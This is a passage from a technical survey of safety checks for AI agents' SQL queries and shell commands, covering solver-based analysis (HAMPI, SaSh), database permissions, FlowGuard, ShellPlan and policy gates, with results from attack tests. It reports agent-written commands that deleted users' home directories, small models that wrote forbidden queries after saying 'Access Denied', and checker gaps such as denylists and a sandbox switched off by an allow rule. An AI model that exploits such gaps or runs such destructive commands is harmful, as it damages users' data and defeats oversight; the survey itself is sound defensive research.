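Limiting the length of strings avoids the problem. *HAMPI* (Kiezun et al., 2012) describes a solver that accepts both regular and context-free conditions, but only for strings of a fixed maximum size. There are finitely many such strings, so every question about them is decidable. HAMPI translates the conditions into a formula about bits and gives that to another solver, instead of trying the strings one by one. For Ana's tool, a developer could ask for an *x* of at most 20 characters that makes the query valid SQL with the word `OR` in it. One possible answer is `2024 OR year = 2023`, which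 has 19 characters.

HAMPI searches only for strings up to a length limit, so if it finds none, longer ones may still exist. A developer can rule these out by making the tool reject any input longer than the limit. Kiezun and colleagues used HAMPI to search for injection vulnerabilities in web applications with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and found it several times faster than CFGAnalyzer, a comparable solver.

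### When a model writes the whole query

All of this work compares the outsider's input with a structure that a programmer intended. Su and Wassermann explicitly assume that the fixed parts of the query represent the programmer's intentions. An agent with a general database tool writes the entire query, so the query has no fixed parts.

If the whole query counts as input, their definition can check only the statement's type, because the root of the parse tree covers the input exactly. A policy that permits complete `SELECT` statements as input then accepts every `SELECT` statement, and one that permits only numbers and strings rejects them all.

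The only record of what the user intended is a question in English. A checker can at most test whether a query stays within fixed limits on what the agent may read and change, and a query can be valid, permitted and still wrong. BIRD, a widely used benchmark, contains 12,751 questions about 95 databases, each question with a correct query. The highest published test result that Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali found was 81.67% (*Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, 2026). Human experts reach about 93% (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, *AGENTNLQ*, 2026).

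### What the syntax tree shows

The simplest check restricts the types of statement an agent can run. AgentNLQ, which Bogdanov and colleagues built at the bank JPMorganChase, turns questions into SQL and should never change a database. Its guard blocks nine types of statement: insert, update, delete, merge, create, alter, drop, truncate and replace. AgentNLQ runs its draft queries and uses the results or error messages to correct them, so every draft needs the guard.

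This list is a denylist, so it allows any statement it leaves out, such as those that change permissions or run stored procedures. An allowlist with the single entry `SELECT` would be shorter and stricter. Bogdanov and colleagues measured AgentNLQ's accuracy and speed, but not how often the guard wrongly allows or blocks a query.

A checker has to visit every node of the query's syntax tree and refuse the query if any node changes data. Checking only the beginning of the statement can miss a change, because PostgreSQL allows a statement that ends in an ordinary `SELECT` to contain a deletion in an earlier clause. If the text contains several statements, the checker has to check each one or refuse the text.

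A checker can also collect the tables and columns that a query uses. If *T* is the set of tables that a user may read, and *C*(*t*) the set of permitted columns in table *t*, a query complies when:

tables(*q*) ⊆ *T*, and columns(*q*, *t*) ⊆ *C*(*t*) for every table *t* in the query

The checker has to cover every column a query uses, including those that don't appear in the result. The query `SELECT count(*) FROM staff WHERE name = 'Bo' AND salary > 50000` returns only a number, but a reader can tell from it whether Bo earns more than 50,000. The checker also needs the database's list of columns, because `SELECT *` stands for all of them and a query can give tables temporary names.

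Function calls are harder to judge, because the parse tree contains a function's name but not its effects. PostgreSQL has built-in functions that advance a counter, change a setting or end another user's session, and a `SELECT` can call them. Developers can add functions that do much more. The safest rule is to allow only functions on a fixed list, such as `count`, `avg` and `lower`.

A row limit restricts how much data an agent receives at once. AgentNLQ's execution tool has one that developers can adjust. It does not restrict how many rows the database reads, and a query that returns a single average can run for hours, so the tool also needs a time limit. A row limit also does not stop an agent from fetching a large table in many small portions.

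### Parameters, views and read-only roles

Databases offer protections that do not depend on a separate checker reading the query correctly. With a parameterised query, the program sends the template and the value separately:

`SELECT title FROM notes WHERE owner = 7 AND year = ?`

The database parses the query template before it fills in the placeholders, so the values cannot change the parse tree. Su and Wassermann note that such placeholders force every input into the position of a literal. Some client libraries imitate this by escaping the value and inserting it into the query text, so their protection depends on the escaping.

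A placeholder cannot stand for a table, a column or a sort order, so the developer has to choose these from a fixed list. If the agent also writes the template, placeholders offer protection only if it writes the template before reading untrusted text, as in designs that fix a plan in advance.

A role is a database account with its own permissions. A developer can give the agent a role that may read certain tables and change nothing. The database then refuses a deletion however the agent has written it, because it checks permissions against its own reading of the query. A view narrows access further. It is a stored query that other queries can treat as a table:

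`CREATE VIEW my_notes AS SELECT title, year FROM notes WHERE owner = 7`

If the agent's role is allowed to read `my_notes` but not `notes`, the input that changed the query's structure in the earlier example does no harm. The condition `year = 2024 OR year = 2023` then returns only Ana's own notes from those two years.

These protections also have gaps. A function may run with the permissions of the person who created it, so the agent can call it to change data that its own role cannot change. PostgreSQL may also run a function in the agent's query on hidden rows before the view filters them out, unless the developer sets an option that prevents this. A read-only role does not stop the agent from sending data it is allowed to read to the wrong person.

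### Language models as judges of access

Some designs leave the decision about permissions to a language model. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, using BIRD and Spider, an older benchmark of the same kind. They gave each database four roles, ranging from one with full access to one with access to only a few harmless tables. A conventional program determined the right decision for each question and role by comparing the tables and columns the question required with the role's permissions.

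They tested three arrangements. In the first, a single model read the policy, decided whether to refuse, and wrote the query. In the second, one model wrote the query and another compared it with the policy. In the third, they fine-tuned a model on examples from Spider. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's refusals that were correct with the share of necessary refusals it made; a perfect score is 1. The ranges cover four models, or two for fine-tuning. The prompts contained no worked examples.

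| Arrangement | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides and writes | 0.60–0.83 | 0.55–0.76 |
| One model writes, another checks | 0.87–0.88 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65–0.66 |

A separate check helped in all these cases, but when the prompts did contain worked examples, GPT-4o-mini scored better without it on both benchmarks. The choice of checking model also affected scores, which fell to between 0.66 and 0.69 on Spider when either of the two smallest models did the checking.

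Longer policies caused more errors. With a separate checking model, the reported share of forbidden queries that got through rose from 5.5% for policies of about 2,700 characters to 33.0% for those of about 22,700. For the fine-tuned model, it rose from 8% to 40%. These rates are uncertain because Klisura and colleagues also report that the checking model made 97.4% of the necessary refusals for the long policies, which would let through at most 2.6% of forbidden queries. One of the two figures must describe something else. F1 also fell, from 0.90 to 0.69, so performance did decline.

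The models were small or dated from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But the experiment also gives a strong reason not to use any model for this decision, because the program that supplied the right answers applies the same subset test as an ordinary syntax-tree check. The policies for BIRD were written as `GRANT` statements, the SQL commands for setting permissions, so a database could have enforced them directly. A model that knows the permissions may still help explain a refusal or find a permitted way to answer the question.

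Some smaller models also began a reply with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query. A program that extracts any SQL from a reply would still run the query.

### Rules that depend on the data

Consider a query for the average salary in each city:

`SELECT city, avg(salary) FROM staff GROUP BY city`

The result may be fit to publish if every city has many employees, but if Oslo has only one, it reveals that person's salary. The query's text and syntax tree are the same in both cases, so no check of the query alone can tell them apart.

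| Rule | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|
| The agent may only read | the syntax tree and the functions it calls |
| The agent may not use the `salary` column | the syntax tree and the list of columns |
| Each published figure covers at least three people | the rows behind each figure |
| School statistics never merge ethnic groups | the rows behind each figure |
| An account may only change from "created" to "verified" | the old and new contents of the row |
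| No unchecked text from strangers reaches the model | the origin of every row behind the result |

The last four rules are among the examples that Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, use to argue that databases should enforce rules about data flow. They call an input row a contributor to an output row if the database used it to compute that output. An administrator writes a rule about contributors, and their prototype, FlowGuard, adds the rule to every query that it concerns. A rule for the salary example could look like this:

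```
POLICY OVER staff
CONSTRAINT count(distinct id) >= 3
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

FlowGuard changes the query so that the database also counts the different employees in each group, and then drops the groups with fewer than three. It counts distinct identifiers because joining `staff` with another table can make one employee appear in several rows. Other rules can cancel the whole query instead. For updates, FlowGuard compares the old and new versions of each row and leaves a row unchanged if the transition is not allowed.

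The main technical question is whether this slows the database down. Older methods record everything that contributed to each result and then test the rule, whereas FlowGuard computes only what the rule needs. On selected queries from TPC-H, a standard database speed test, FlowGuard added almost no time in most cases, while the older methods added at least ten times as much. The test used one simple rule, so it does not show how FlowGuard would perform with the thousands of rules a large organisation might write.

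Summers and colleagues also propose a rule against prompt injection. Each row has a mark that records whether its text has been checked, and FlowGuard removes any result that draws on an unchecked row. This prevents unchecked text from reaching the model through a query, but the defence then depends on the quality of the check. They suggest validation by a user or a regular expression, and a regular expression is unlikely to recognise every harmful instruction written in ordinary language.

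Queries that are each permitted can also break a rule together. An agent could ask for the total salary of all ten employees in Oslo, and then for the total of the nine who joined before this year. Each total covers at least three people, but the difference between the totals is the newest employee's salary. Summers and colleagues leave such sequences as an open problem. They suggest starting with rules whose violations no later query can undo. They also have no general method yet for following data after it leaves the database, for example when an agent saves a query result to a file.

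## Predicting what a shell program will do to files

Whether a shell command harms a file often depends on the commands before it. A deletion can destroy the wrong directory if an earlier `cd` failed. Lazarek and colleagues built SaSh to find such mistakes before a script runs. SaSh uses symbolic execution to record what each command would do to the files. Symbols stand for values that are unknown before the script runs, such as the user's home directory.

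### The mistake in the Steam updater

The script behind the Steam accident of 2015 has 450 lines, but two of them are enough to explain the damage:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# more than 300 other lines
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line is meant to store the script's directory in `STEAMROOT`. It takes `$0`, the path the user started the script with, removes the file name and enters the remaining directory with `cd`. The `&&` operator runs `echo` only if `cd` succeeds, and `echo` prints the current directory, `$PWD`. The `rm` line deletes everything in `STEAMROOT` to make room for a new version.

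If a user starts the script as `/opt/steam/update.sh`, `STEAMROOT` becomes `/opt/steam`. If the user starts it as `update.sh` from inside that directory, the path has no directory part, so `cd` fails. Since `echo` never runs, `STEAMROOT` is empty, and the deletion becomes `rm -rf /*`.

### Two paths and two solver queries

SaSh does not know how a user will start the script, so it represents the value of `${0%/*}` by a symbol that can stand for any text. At `&&` it copies its state and follows both outcomes:

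| | `cd` succeeds | `cd` fails |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the substitution | the current directory | nothing |
| Condition on `STEAMROOT` | equal to `$PWD` | empty |
| Argument of `rm` | everything in `$PWD` | `/*` |

When SaSh reaches `rm`, it adds the assertion that the command deletes no critical path, such as `/` or `/home`. Let *P* be the path condition, which contains everything that must be true for the script to take this path, and let *S* be the assertion. SaSh uses the solver Z3 to answer two questions:

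- Is *P* satisfiable?
- Is *P* ∧ *S* satisfiable?

SaSh reports a bug if the script can take the path and the assertion always fails on that path.

On the path where `cd` fails, *P* requires `STEAMROOT` to be empty. No value of any other unknown can then make deleting `/*` acceptable, so SaSh warns that an empty `STEAMROOT` leads to this deletion. On the path where `cd` succeeds, the solver can set `$PWD` to `/opt/steam`, which satisfies both *P* and *S*, so SaSh gives no warning.

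In a repaired version, the script runs `rm` only after testing that `STEAMROOT` is not empty. If `cd` fails, the execution path to `rm` requires `STEAMROOT` to be both empty and not empty. This makes *P* unsatisfiable, so the script can never take this path and SaSh gives no warning.

### Describing what a command does

SaSh can interpret the shell's own constructs and built-in commands, including `cd`, but `rm` is a separate program. For such programs it needs a specification with three parts: a condition on how a script should use the command, the effects if the command succeeds, and the effects if it fails. Lazarek and colleagues wrote these by hand. Simplified, four of them are:

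| Command | Usage condition | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cat p` | *p* is a file | the script has read *p*, and the output is an unknown text | nothing known |
| `rm p` | *p* is a file that the script has read | *p* no longer exists | nothing changes |
| `rm -r p` | *p* is a directory, or a file that the script has read | *p* no longer exists | nothing changes |
| `test a = b` | none | *a* equals *b* | *a* differs from *b* |

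To detect lost data, SaSh uses the condition that `rm` should apply only to files that the script has read. It warns only if it can show that this condition is false. It has no information about files that existed before the script started, so deleting one of them causes no warning. A script that moves one file to `x.txt` and then moves another to the same name does cause a warning, because the second move destroys contents that nothing has read.

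To choose a specification, SaSh has to know which options a command uses. It assumes that every unknown word is an ordinary argument, not an option. Shseer, an earlier system from the same university that Narsipur describes in *Statically Analyzing Shell Scripts and Their Effects in Context*, makes the same assumption. Narsipur explains that `rm $1 $2` could delete two files, or one directory if `$1` is `-r`, and that the number of such combinations grows exponentially.

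Writing specifications by hand is slow, and Shseer had them for only six file utilities: `rm`, `mv`, `cp`, `mkdir`, `cat` and `touch`. In *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) propose deriving specifications from manuals. A language model would translate a manual page into a precise list of the command's options and arguments. Another program would generate many valid calls, run them in test environments, record what they do to the files, and turn the records into specifications. Li's rival design, ShellPlan, also depends on descriptions of each program's arguments.

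### The file system as an array

SaSh represents the file system as a flat map from paths to states. Each path leads to a file, a directory or nothing, with a note on whether the script has read it. In the solver, this map is an SMT array, a standard data type with two operations. The operation select(*A*, *p*) returns the entry for *p*, and store(*A*, *p*, *s*) returns a copy of *A* in which the entry for *p* is *s*. They obey this rule:

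select(store(*A*, *p*, *s*), *q*) = *s* if *p* = *q*, and select(*A*, *q*) otherwise

Suppose a script runs `rm a.txt` and then `cat a.txt`. The first command changes the array from *A* to store(*A*, `a.txt`, deleted). The second requires the entry for `a.txt` to be a file, but by the rule it is "deleted". The requirement cannot be satisfied, so SaSh warns that `cat` will fail.

The paths may also contain unknown parts, since the rule only needs to compare them. After `rm "$1"`, the command `cat "$2"` fails if `$1` and `$2` name the same file. The solver can avoid this failure by finding different values for them, so SaSh gives no warning.

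A flat map does not record which files are inside which directories. Running `rm -r "$1"` also deletes `"$1/config"`, but the two paths are separate entries in the map, so marking `"$1"` as deleted leaves the entry for `"$1/config"` unchanged. A checker therefore cannot tell from the map alone that a later `cat "$1/config"` must fail.

Shseer handles this case because it represents the file system as a graph. It resolves a path from the root, name by name, and requires every name before the last to refer to a directory. Each directory has an extra node for all the files the script has not mentioned, so a command such as `rm /etc/*` can affect them too. When a script copies a directory, Shseer links the original to the copy, and anything it later infers about a file in one also applies to the other. The graph is more accurate than a flat map but more complicated. Lazarek and colleagues chose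 the flat map because it is simple and fast, and it was still enough to find real bugs.

### Approximating the expanded words

The string constraints in the earlier sections can describe an expanded word very precisely, but SaSh keeps much less information. If it cannot compute a word's exact value, it keeps only a known beginning, a known ending, and the minimum and maximum number of fields into which the shell may split the word.

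| Word | Known beginning | Known ending | Number of fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"backup/$f"` | `backup/` | none | 1 |
| `$d/usr` | none | `/usr` | 1 or more |
| `*.txt` | none | none | 1 or more |
| `$((n+1))` | none | none | 1 |

These facts are enough to catch some subtle mistakes. For example, the test `[ $(cat a.txt) = "a b" ]` can never succeed. If the file contains `a b`, the shell splits the output into two words and the test receives too many arguments. If the output is a single word, it has no space, so it cannot equal `a b`.

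SaSh also detects that `$d/usr` may split, and that `/usr` may then become a separate argument. The list encoding in the section on shell features gives the exact values of *d* for which this happens. A developer could use these values to prove that a particular restriction on *d* is sufficient, but couldn't prove it from SaSh's three facts.

SaSh loses other connections between values too. If a word contains two unknown values, as in `"$d/$f"`, SaSh replaces both, and the slash between them, with one new symbol. Removing a suffix from an unknown value also produces a new symbol with no connection to the old one. A transducer could represent `${0%/*}` exactly, but the Steam analysis does not need that precision, because `cd` can fail on arbitrary text just as it fails on `update.sh`. Narsipur left suffix constraints out of Shseer for this reason, and because they are hard for solvers to handle.

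### Reaching the dangerous line

The Steam script has 83 explicit branching points before the dangerous deletion. If each doubled the number of paths, there would be 2⁸³, far too many to examine. To reduce the number, SaSh merges paths that reach the same modelled state. For example, if one branch writes `1` to a file and the other writes `2`, SaSh merges them because it doesn't model file contents. It also unrolls most loops only three times.

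Before the full analysis, SaSh makes a quick pass that follows only one side of every branch, the one with more commands that can destroy something, such as `rm`. This pass may use up to a third of the time limit. It helps most with long scripts. In debootstrap, a script that installs a basic Debian system, 276 lines separate a mistaken assignment from the deletion it affects, and they include an option parser with 20 cases inside a loop. SaSh found this bug in 30 seconds with the quick pass and the other optimisations, but did not find it in an hour without them.

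### Results on known and new bugs

Lazarek and colleagues collected 61 shell programs with 116 documented bugs from code repositories, question-and-answer sites and bug trackers. With a limit of one minute per program, SaSh found 115 of the bugs, 97 of them within a second. It did not warn about any of the 116 bugs in the repaired versions of the programs.

The bug SaSh missed is in another version of debootstrap. When a user asks for a list of packages and names a target directory, the script prints the list and then deletes the directory. Deleting a directory the user has named is often correct, so only the user's intention makes this a bug. SaSh could treat every directory a user names as critical, but that would produce many spurious warnings.

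For comparison, Lazarek and colleagues ran ShellCheck on the same programs and gave it credit for any warning related to a bug, even if the warning did not describe the bug correctly.

| Test | SaSh | ShellCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Documented bugs found, of 116 | 115 | 42 |
| Found bugs whose warning disappears after the repair | 115 of 115 | 35 of 42 |
| Bugs found in rewritten programs, of 42 | 42 | 0 |

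For the last row, the researchers took the programs with the 42 bugs that ShellCheck had found and rewrote them without changing their behaviour. In the Steam script, moving a slash from the `rm` line to the assignment was enough to hide the bug from ShellCheck. They wrote these versions to show the weakness of matching syntax, so the zero does not measure how often ShellCheck misses bugs in ordinary scripts. Almost half of the 42 bugs were in a single backup script whose author had used the wrong comment marks.

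Six of the 61 programs are short commands that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote as a coding agent, according to users' reports. Two of them deleted the user's home directory. Another failed to change directory and then deleted files in the wrong place, as in the Steam accident. SaSh found all eight bugs in these six programs and took at most 0.12 seconds on each program. That is fast enough to check a command while an agent waits, but none of the six was an attack.

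The high detection rate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tested SaSh on the same programs from which they derived the eight classes of misbehaviour it looks for. These classes include dangerous deletions, lost data, commands that are certain to fail, and conditions that never change.

Better evidence comes from scripts that nobody had selected for their bugs. Lazarek and colleagues ran SaSh on open-source projects and reported 70 new bugs in 44 of them, including PyTorch, Kubernetes and Next.js. The maintainers had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing. Some of the bugs could delete the wrong files, but many only disabled an error check or stopped an installation.

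The rate of false alarms on ordinary scripts is less clear. In the repaired programs, the researchers checked only whether the warning about the old bug had gone. They also ran SaSh on 119 correct scripts, and it finished 77 within a second and 110 within a minute, but they do not report how many warnings it gave. For the 70 new bugs, they inspected each warning by hand before reporting it and do not say how many they rejected.

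### Must it go wrong, or can it go wrong?

For most of its checks, SaSh warns only if a path must go wrong. A gate that has to stop an attacker needs to know whether a path can go wrong. With *P* and *S* as before, the two questions lead to different solver queries:

| Question | The checker objects if |
|---|---|
| Must this path go wrong? | *P* is satisfiable and *P* ∧ *S* is not |
| Can this path go wrong? | *P* ∧ ¬*S* is satisfiable |

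A script that contains only `rm -r "$1"` may delete an unimportant directory or `/home`, depending on the argument the user gives. Lazarek and colleagues chose not to warn about hostile values such as `/home`, because such warnings would apply to the vast majority of practical `rm` commands.

The repaired Steam script shows what this choice leaves out. Lazarek and colleagues describe the repair as safe in every environment, but it only tests whether `STEAMROOT` is empty. If the script is in the root directory and a user starts it there as `./update.sh`, `cd` succeeds and `STEAMROOT` is `/`. The test passes, and `rm` deletes everything it can. SaSh doesn't find this value, as a query about what can go wrong would, because `/opt/steam` still satisfies the assertion on the same execution path. Hardly anyone keeps an updater in the root directory, but an attacker who can choose where the script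 runs could exploit this gap. A repair in the researchers' 2025 proposal converts the file path to its standard form and compares it with `/`, which catches both an empty `STEAMROOT` and one set to `/`.

SaSh makes an exception for unquoted variables. It warns about a word such as `$d/usr` in a deletion if the shell could split it dangerously, even though most values of *d* contain no blanks. The warning is useful because missing quotes are usually a mistake and easy to fix.

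The effect of SaSh's approximations also depends on whether a checker looks for paths that must go wrong or paths that can go wrong. Suppose a script uses a `case` statement to accept a name *f* only if it contains no slash, and then runs `rm "backup/$f"`. SaSh does not record this restriction on *f*. Because SaSh looks for paths that must go wrong, the missing information can only suppress a warning. A checker that looked for paths that can go wrong would raise a false alarm, because as far as it could tell, *f* might be `../notes/a.txt`. A checker with full string constraints could include the pattern and avoid that alarm.

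### What a checker for agents would have to change

Turning SaSh into a sound check would take more than changing the solver query. SaSh also leaves out many things that could happen, and a gate would have to include them.

| Situation | SaSh | A sound gate | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command might fail | considers failure only where the script branches on it | considers full and partial failure of every command | many more paths |
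| A program has no specification | assumes it has no effects | assumes it can do anything | an alarm for every such program |
| An unknown word might be an option | treats it as an ordinary argument | considers every option | alarms unless the word follows an end-of-options marker |
| `eval` runs a text | follows it only if the text is known | assumes that an unknown text can do anything | an alarm for every unknown text |
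| A loop may run many times | usually examines three rounds | covers every possible round | alarms for loops without a known limit |
| The time limit expires | reports the bugs found so far | denies or escalates the command | alarms for long scripts |

Ten commands that can each succeed or fail have 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes, not counting partial failures. The command `rm a b c` alone can leave any subset of its three files behind. When Lazarek and colleagues switched off SaSh's optimistic assumptions and optimisations, it found only 97 of the 116 bugs within a minute, probably in part because it had more paths to explore. Agents usually write short commands, so the growth in combinations would matter less for those commands than for a script like the Steam updater.

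A gate also needs a better model of the file system. The model has to include the fact that deleting a directory deletes its contents, as Shseer's does, and that two different paths can lead to the same file. Neither SaSh nor Shseer has a state for symbolic links, which can let a command change a file far from the path it names.

Despite these costs, a gate has an advantage over a tool for developers because it runs on the same machine as the command and can look up the current directory, the variables and the existing files. Shseer already has an option to start from the real environment. In the Steam example, the gate would have the value of `$0` and could determine whether `cd` will succeed. Once no unknown values remain, the gate can determine whether a command will go wrong, not just whether it could, which removes the false alarms that unknown values cause. The result is valid only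 if no other process changes the files before the command runs.

Ana's command, `wc $FLAGS ~/notes/*.txt 'to do' > total.txt`, would be fairly easy to decide this way. SaSh would not warn about the redirection, because it has no information on whether `total.txt` exists. A gate could look up the file, read the value of `FLAGS`, and use a short specification of `wc`, which reads files but changes none. It would then escalate the command only if `total.txt` already had contents worth protecting.

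Programs without specifications would probably cause most of the remaining false alarms. Shseer has a setting that treats such programs as able to do anything and discards everything it has inferred about the files after one runs. Narsipur calls this the only sound choice but made it optional, because most real scripts contain such programs. An agent that develops software constantly runs compilers, package managers and its own test programs. A gate that escalated all of these to the user would interrupt so often that the user might start approving commands without reading them.

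Specifications derived from manuals and test runs would leave fewer unknown programs, but a test run shows only what a program did in that environment and cannot rule out other effects under conditions an attacker might arrange. For scripts that static analysis cannot settle, the 2025 proposal by Lazarek and colleagues adds a monitor that stops a script just before a dangerous action. The monitor would spare the user some escalations, but the script's earlier commands would already have taken effect.

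## Running only the plan that was checked

When a checker approves a command string and a shell then runs it, safety depends on both parsing the string the same way. A program can avoid this dependence by starting the approved programs itself, without a shell.

### Starting one program without a shell

OpenStack's *Use subprocess securely* gives a small example in Python. A function receives the name of a server and calls `ping`, a program that tests whether the server responds. If the function puts the name into a command string for a shell, a name with a semicolon in it can add a second command. The corrected function passes a list instead:

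```
args = ['ping', '-c', '1', myserver]
subprocess.check_output(args, shell=False)
```

The list becomes the argument vector of `ping`. No shell reads it, so a semicolon, space or quotation mark in the server's name is an ordinary character and needs no escaping. The earlier `grep` tool could start its program the same way, and its developer would no longer need the proof about quoting.

According to its documentation, Python's *subprocess* module is meant to replace several older functions, including `os.system`, which hands a string to a shell. The module starts a shell only if the programmer asks for one, according to a copy of the documentation on remotebranch.eu. On Windows, however, the operating system may run a batch file through a shell anyway.

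The program still interprets its own arguments, so it can treat a value that begins with a hyphen as an option, as in the `grep` template. Pyre's *6065*, which explains a warning from a Python analysis tool, notes that untrusted arguments to some programs can even cause other code to run.

### From a command string to a plan

A single argument list is too limited for an agent that writes pipelines, variables and wildcards. ShellPlan, the design that Li proposes, extends the direct start to a larger part of the shell language. It compiles the command string once into a plan and checks the plan. If the plan passes, ShellPlan carries it out with `execve`, the system call that starts a program from a path and an argument vector. A plan has one of these forms:

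```
plan → command
plan → plan ; plan
plan → plan && plan
plan → plan || plan
plan → plan | plan
```

Each command consists of optional variable assignments, a program name, arguments and redirections. The program name must be fixed text, but arguments may contain variables, wildcards and command substitutions. Each substitution contains a smaller plan. The grammar has no loops or function definitions. ShellPlan also escalates some very common features, including `cd`, the tilde and brace lists such as `{a,b}`.

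ShellPlan uses a list of permitted syntax and escalates any construct that is not on it. Joshi presents this as one of two options. The other is a list of unsafe syntax, which interrupts the user less often but, like any denylist, misses unsafe constructs that are not listed.

The checker would reject Ana's command, `wc $FLAGS ~/notes/*.txt 'to do' > total.txt`, because it contains a tilde. A read-only policy would also rule out the redirection. If her agent is working in her home directory, it could write `wc $FLAGS notes/*.txt 'to do'` instead, which compiles to a plan with one command and three arguments.

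### What each program may receive

Before anything runs, ShellPlan checks every command in the plan, including those inside substitutions. The policy must permit the program, and assignments may set only variables for language, time zone and display. For 20 common programs, ShellPlan also has a specification that lists the permitted options and limits the number of other arguments. It escalates any use outside that specification.

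| Program | Restriction | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `uniq` | at most one file name | `uniq` writes its output to a second file if the command names one |
| `sort` | no option for an output file or a compression program | writing a file or starting another program |
| `rg`, a search tool | no option for a preprocessor | starting another program on the files it searches |
| `sed`, a text editor for scripts | the script must pass `sed`'s own sandbox mode | editing scripts that write files or run commands |
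| `git` | six read-only subcommands | subcommands that change the repository |

These specifications address the problem that remained for checkers with good parsers, which still allowed many harmful arguments to permitted programs.

Git needs a further check because a repository's configuration can make Git start other programs, even during a command that only displays information. Whoever supplied the repository may have written that configuration. ShellPlan therefore reads the configuration first with a few fixed queries and continues only if every setting is on an allowlist. It does the same for any repositories nested inside the project. It also rejects a pipeline in which another command could write a file while Git is running, since that command might change the configuration after the check.

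### Checks while the plan runs

A check before expansion cannot cover the value of `$FLAGS`, so ShellPlan expands the words itself and checks the resulting arguments again. If `FLAGS` contains `-l -w`, ShellPlan compares both options with the specification of `wc`. If the value contains an option that the specification does not permit, ShellPlan stops before starting `wc`. It also stops if an unquoted variable produces a wildcard character. If the arguments pass, `wc` receives exactly the words ShellPlan checked.

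A late refusal cannot undo earlier commands. In a plan with `;`, the first command may already have finished when ShellPlan refuses the second.

Redirections also need two checks. Under a read-only policy, output may go only to `/dev/null`, which discards everything written to it. A policy can instead allow writes inside the workspace, the project directory where the agent works. ShellPlan checks the path in advance, but another process could replace a directory in that path with a symbolic link before the file is opened, and the write would then go to a different location.

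To prevent this, ShellPlan opens the directories one at a time, starting from the workspace, and refuses any symbolic link on the way. It then opens the file without emptying it and confirms that it is an ordinary file with only one name. A second name could be outside the workspace, and writing to the file under one name changes its contents under both. ShellPlan empties the file only after these checks.

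Li tested this with a process that kept switching a directory between a real directory and a link to an outside location. In 1,000 rounds, ShellPlan never wrote outside the workspace, and it wrote inside the workspace in 83. In 741 rounds it stopped with an unhandled error because the directory had disappeared during a check. This is safe but would be annoying in regular use.

ShellPlan never changes the operating system's sandbox when it approves a command, so a wrongly approved command still runs under whatever sandbox the user has set up. This avoids the confinement fault found in one deployed agent, where matching an allow rule switched the sandbox off.

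### Tying an approval to one action

*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a related gate that checks actions rather than shell text. An action contains an operation, the files it affects, their locations after resolving symbolic links, and the program's identity. Agents can submit actions directly in this form. A separate component can translate command strings into actions, but it does not try to interpret pipelines or substitutions.

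When the gate approves an action, it issues a single-use credential that covers the full argument vector, the identity of each file and a fingerprint of the contents. If any of these changes between approval and execution, the credential no longer matches and the action fails.

In a test of 65 commands, 25 had forbidden effects without the gate and none did with it. The gate blocked none of the harmless commands. Jing is an independent researcher who tested his own system, and the sample is small. Like ShellPlan, the gate does not track how one command changes the state for the next.

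### The two theorems

Li proves two theorems about ShellPlan. The first has two parts:

- If ShellPlan cannot compile a command string, or the plan fails the check before execution, it starts none of the string's commands and opens none of its redirection targets. It runs at most a few fixed queries, such as those that read Git's configuration.
- If the plan passes, every program that ShellPlan starts is either one of those queries or a command from the plan that has also passed the checks after expansion. ShellPlan never gives any part of the string to a shell.

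The proof uses induction on how deeply plans are nested. The plan inside a substitution is always smaller than the plan around it, and ShellPlan's code starts commands only after the checks.

This theorem does not cover what the programs do once they are running. The second theorem covers their effects, but only for plans in which every program has a specification. It states that such a plan starts only the programs in the plan, the fixed queries, and helpers named in trusted settings. The only files it changes are permitted redirection targets, temporary files of `sort`, an index that Git refreshes when it displays a repository's status, and whatever those helpers write. ShellPlan is therefore close to a sound check for these plans under a read-only policy.

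The second theorem assumes that an attacker controls only files inside the workspace and the text that the agent reads. Programs and settings outside the workspace, and the variables that ShellPlan inherits, must be trustworthy. The theorem also assumes that each specified program behaves as its specification implies, for example that `wc` with permitted options writes no files.

The proof depends most on its assumption about how programs behave. It does not cover the internals of `wc` or `sort`, so a wrong specification would make its conclusion false even if the reasoning were valid. Li therefore tested parts of this assumption. One test checked, for 1,213 options, whether ShellPlan and the program agree on which ones take the next word as a value. A disagreement might lead ShellPlan to treat a file name as an option's value, or the reverse. The first round found nine disagreements and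 the final one found none. In another test, Li combined 85 permitted Git settings with nine subcommands, and none of the 765 runs started an unexpected program.

Neither test covers every effect of every permitted option. Both used particular Linux versions of the programs, so the results may not hold for the versions on a Mac. The theorem does not guarantee secrecy, because a permitted program may read private files outside the workspace.

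### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Under read-only policies, ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 active attack cases that Li had used to test eight deployed checkers. It escalated 12 of 161 harmless read-only commands (7.5%) and admitted none of the 316 commands that were not read-only. The two strictest deployed checkers each escalated more than twice as many of the harmless commands and admitted 2 of the 316.

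Li also ran complete agents with ten models. Each model attempted nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones, first with no checker and then with each of three checkers. No human was available to approve escalated commands, so the agents had to find another way or give up.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
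| None | 62 | 93 | 0 ms |
| A deployed agent's prefix rules | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Remote language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

ShellPlan stopped all 90 attacks but also caused the most failures on harmless tasks. The attack result is statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 4%. In a further test with 250 disguised attacks, none succeeded against ShellPlan, while 146 succeeded without a checker.

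The smaller models accounted for most of the lost tasks. The six frontier models completed all 60 harmless tasks without ShellPlan and 56 with it, while the four smaller models completed 33 of 40 without it and 18 with it. When ShellPlan refuses a command, the agent has to express the same request in simpler syntax, and stronger models are better at this. Across all models, agents still finished 36 of the 54 harmless tasks in which ShellPlan escalated something.

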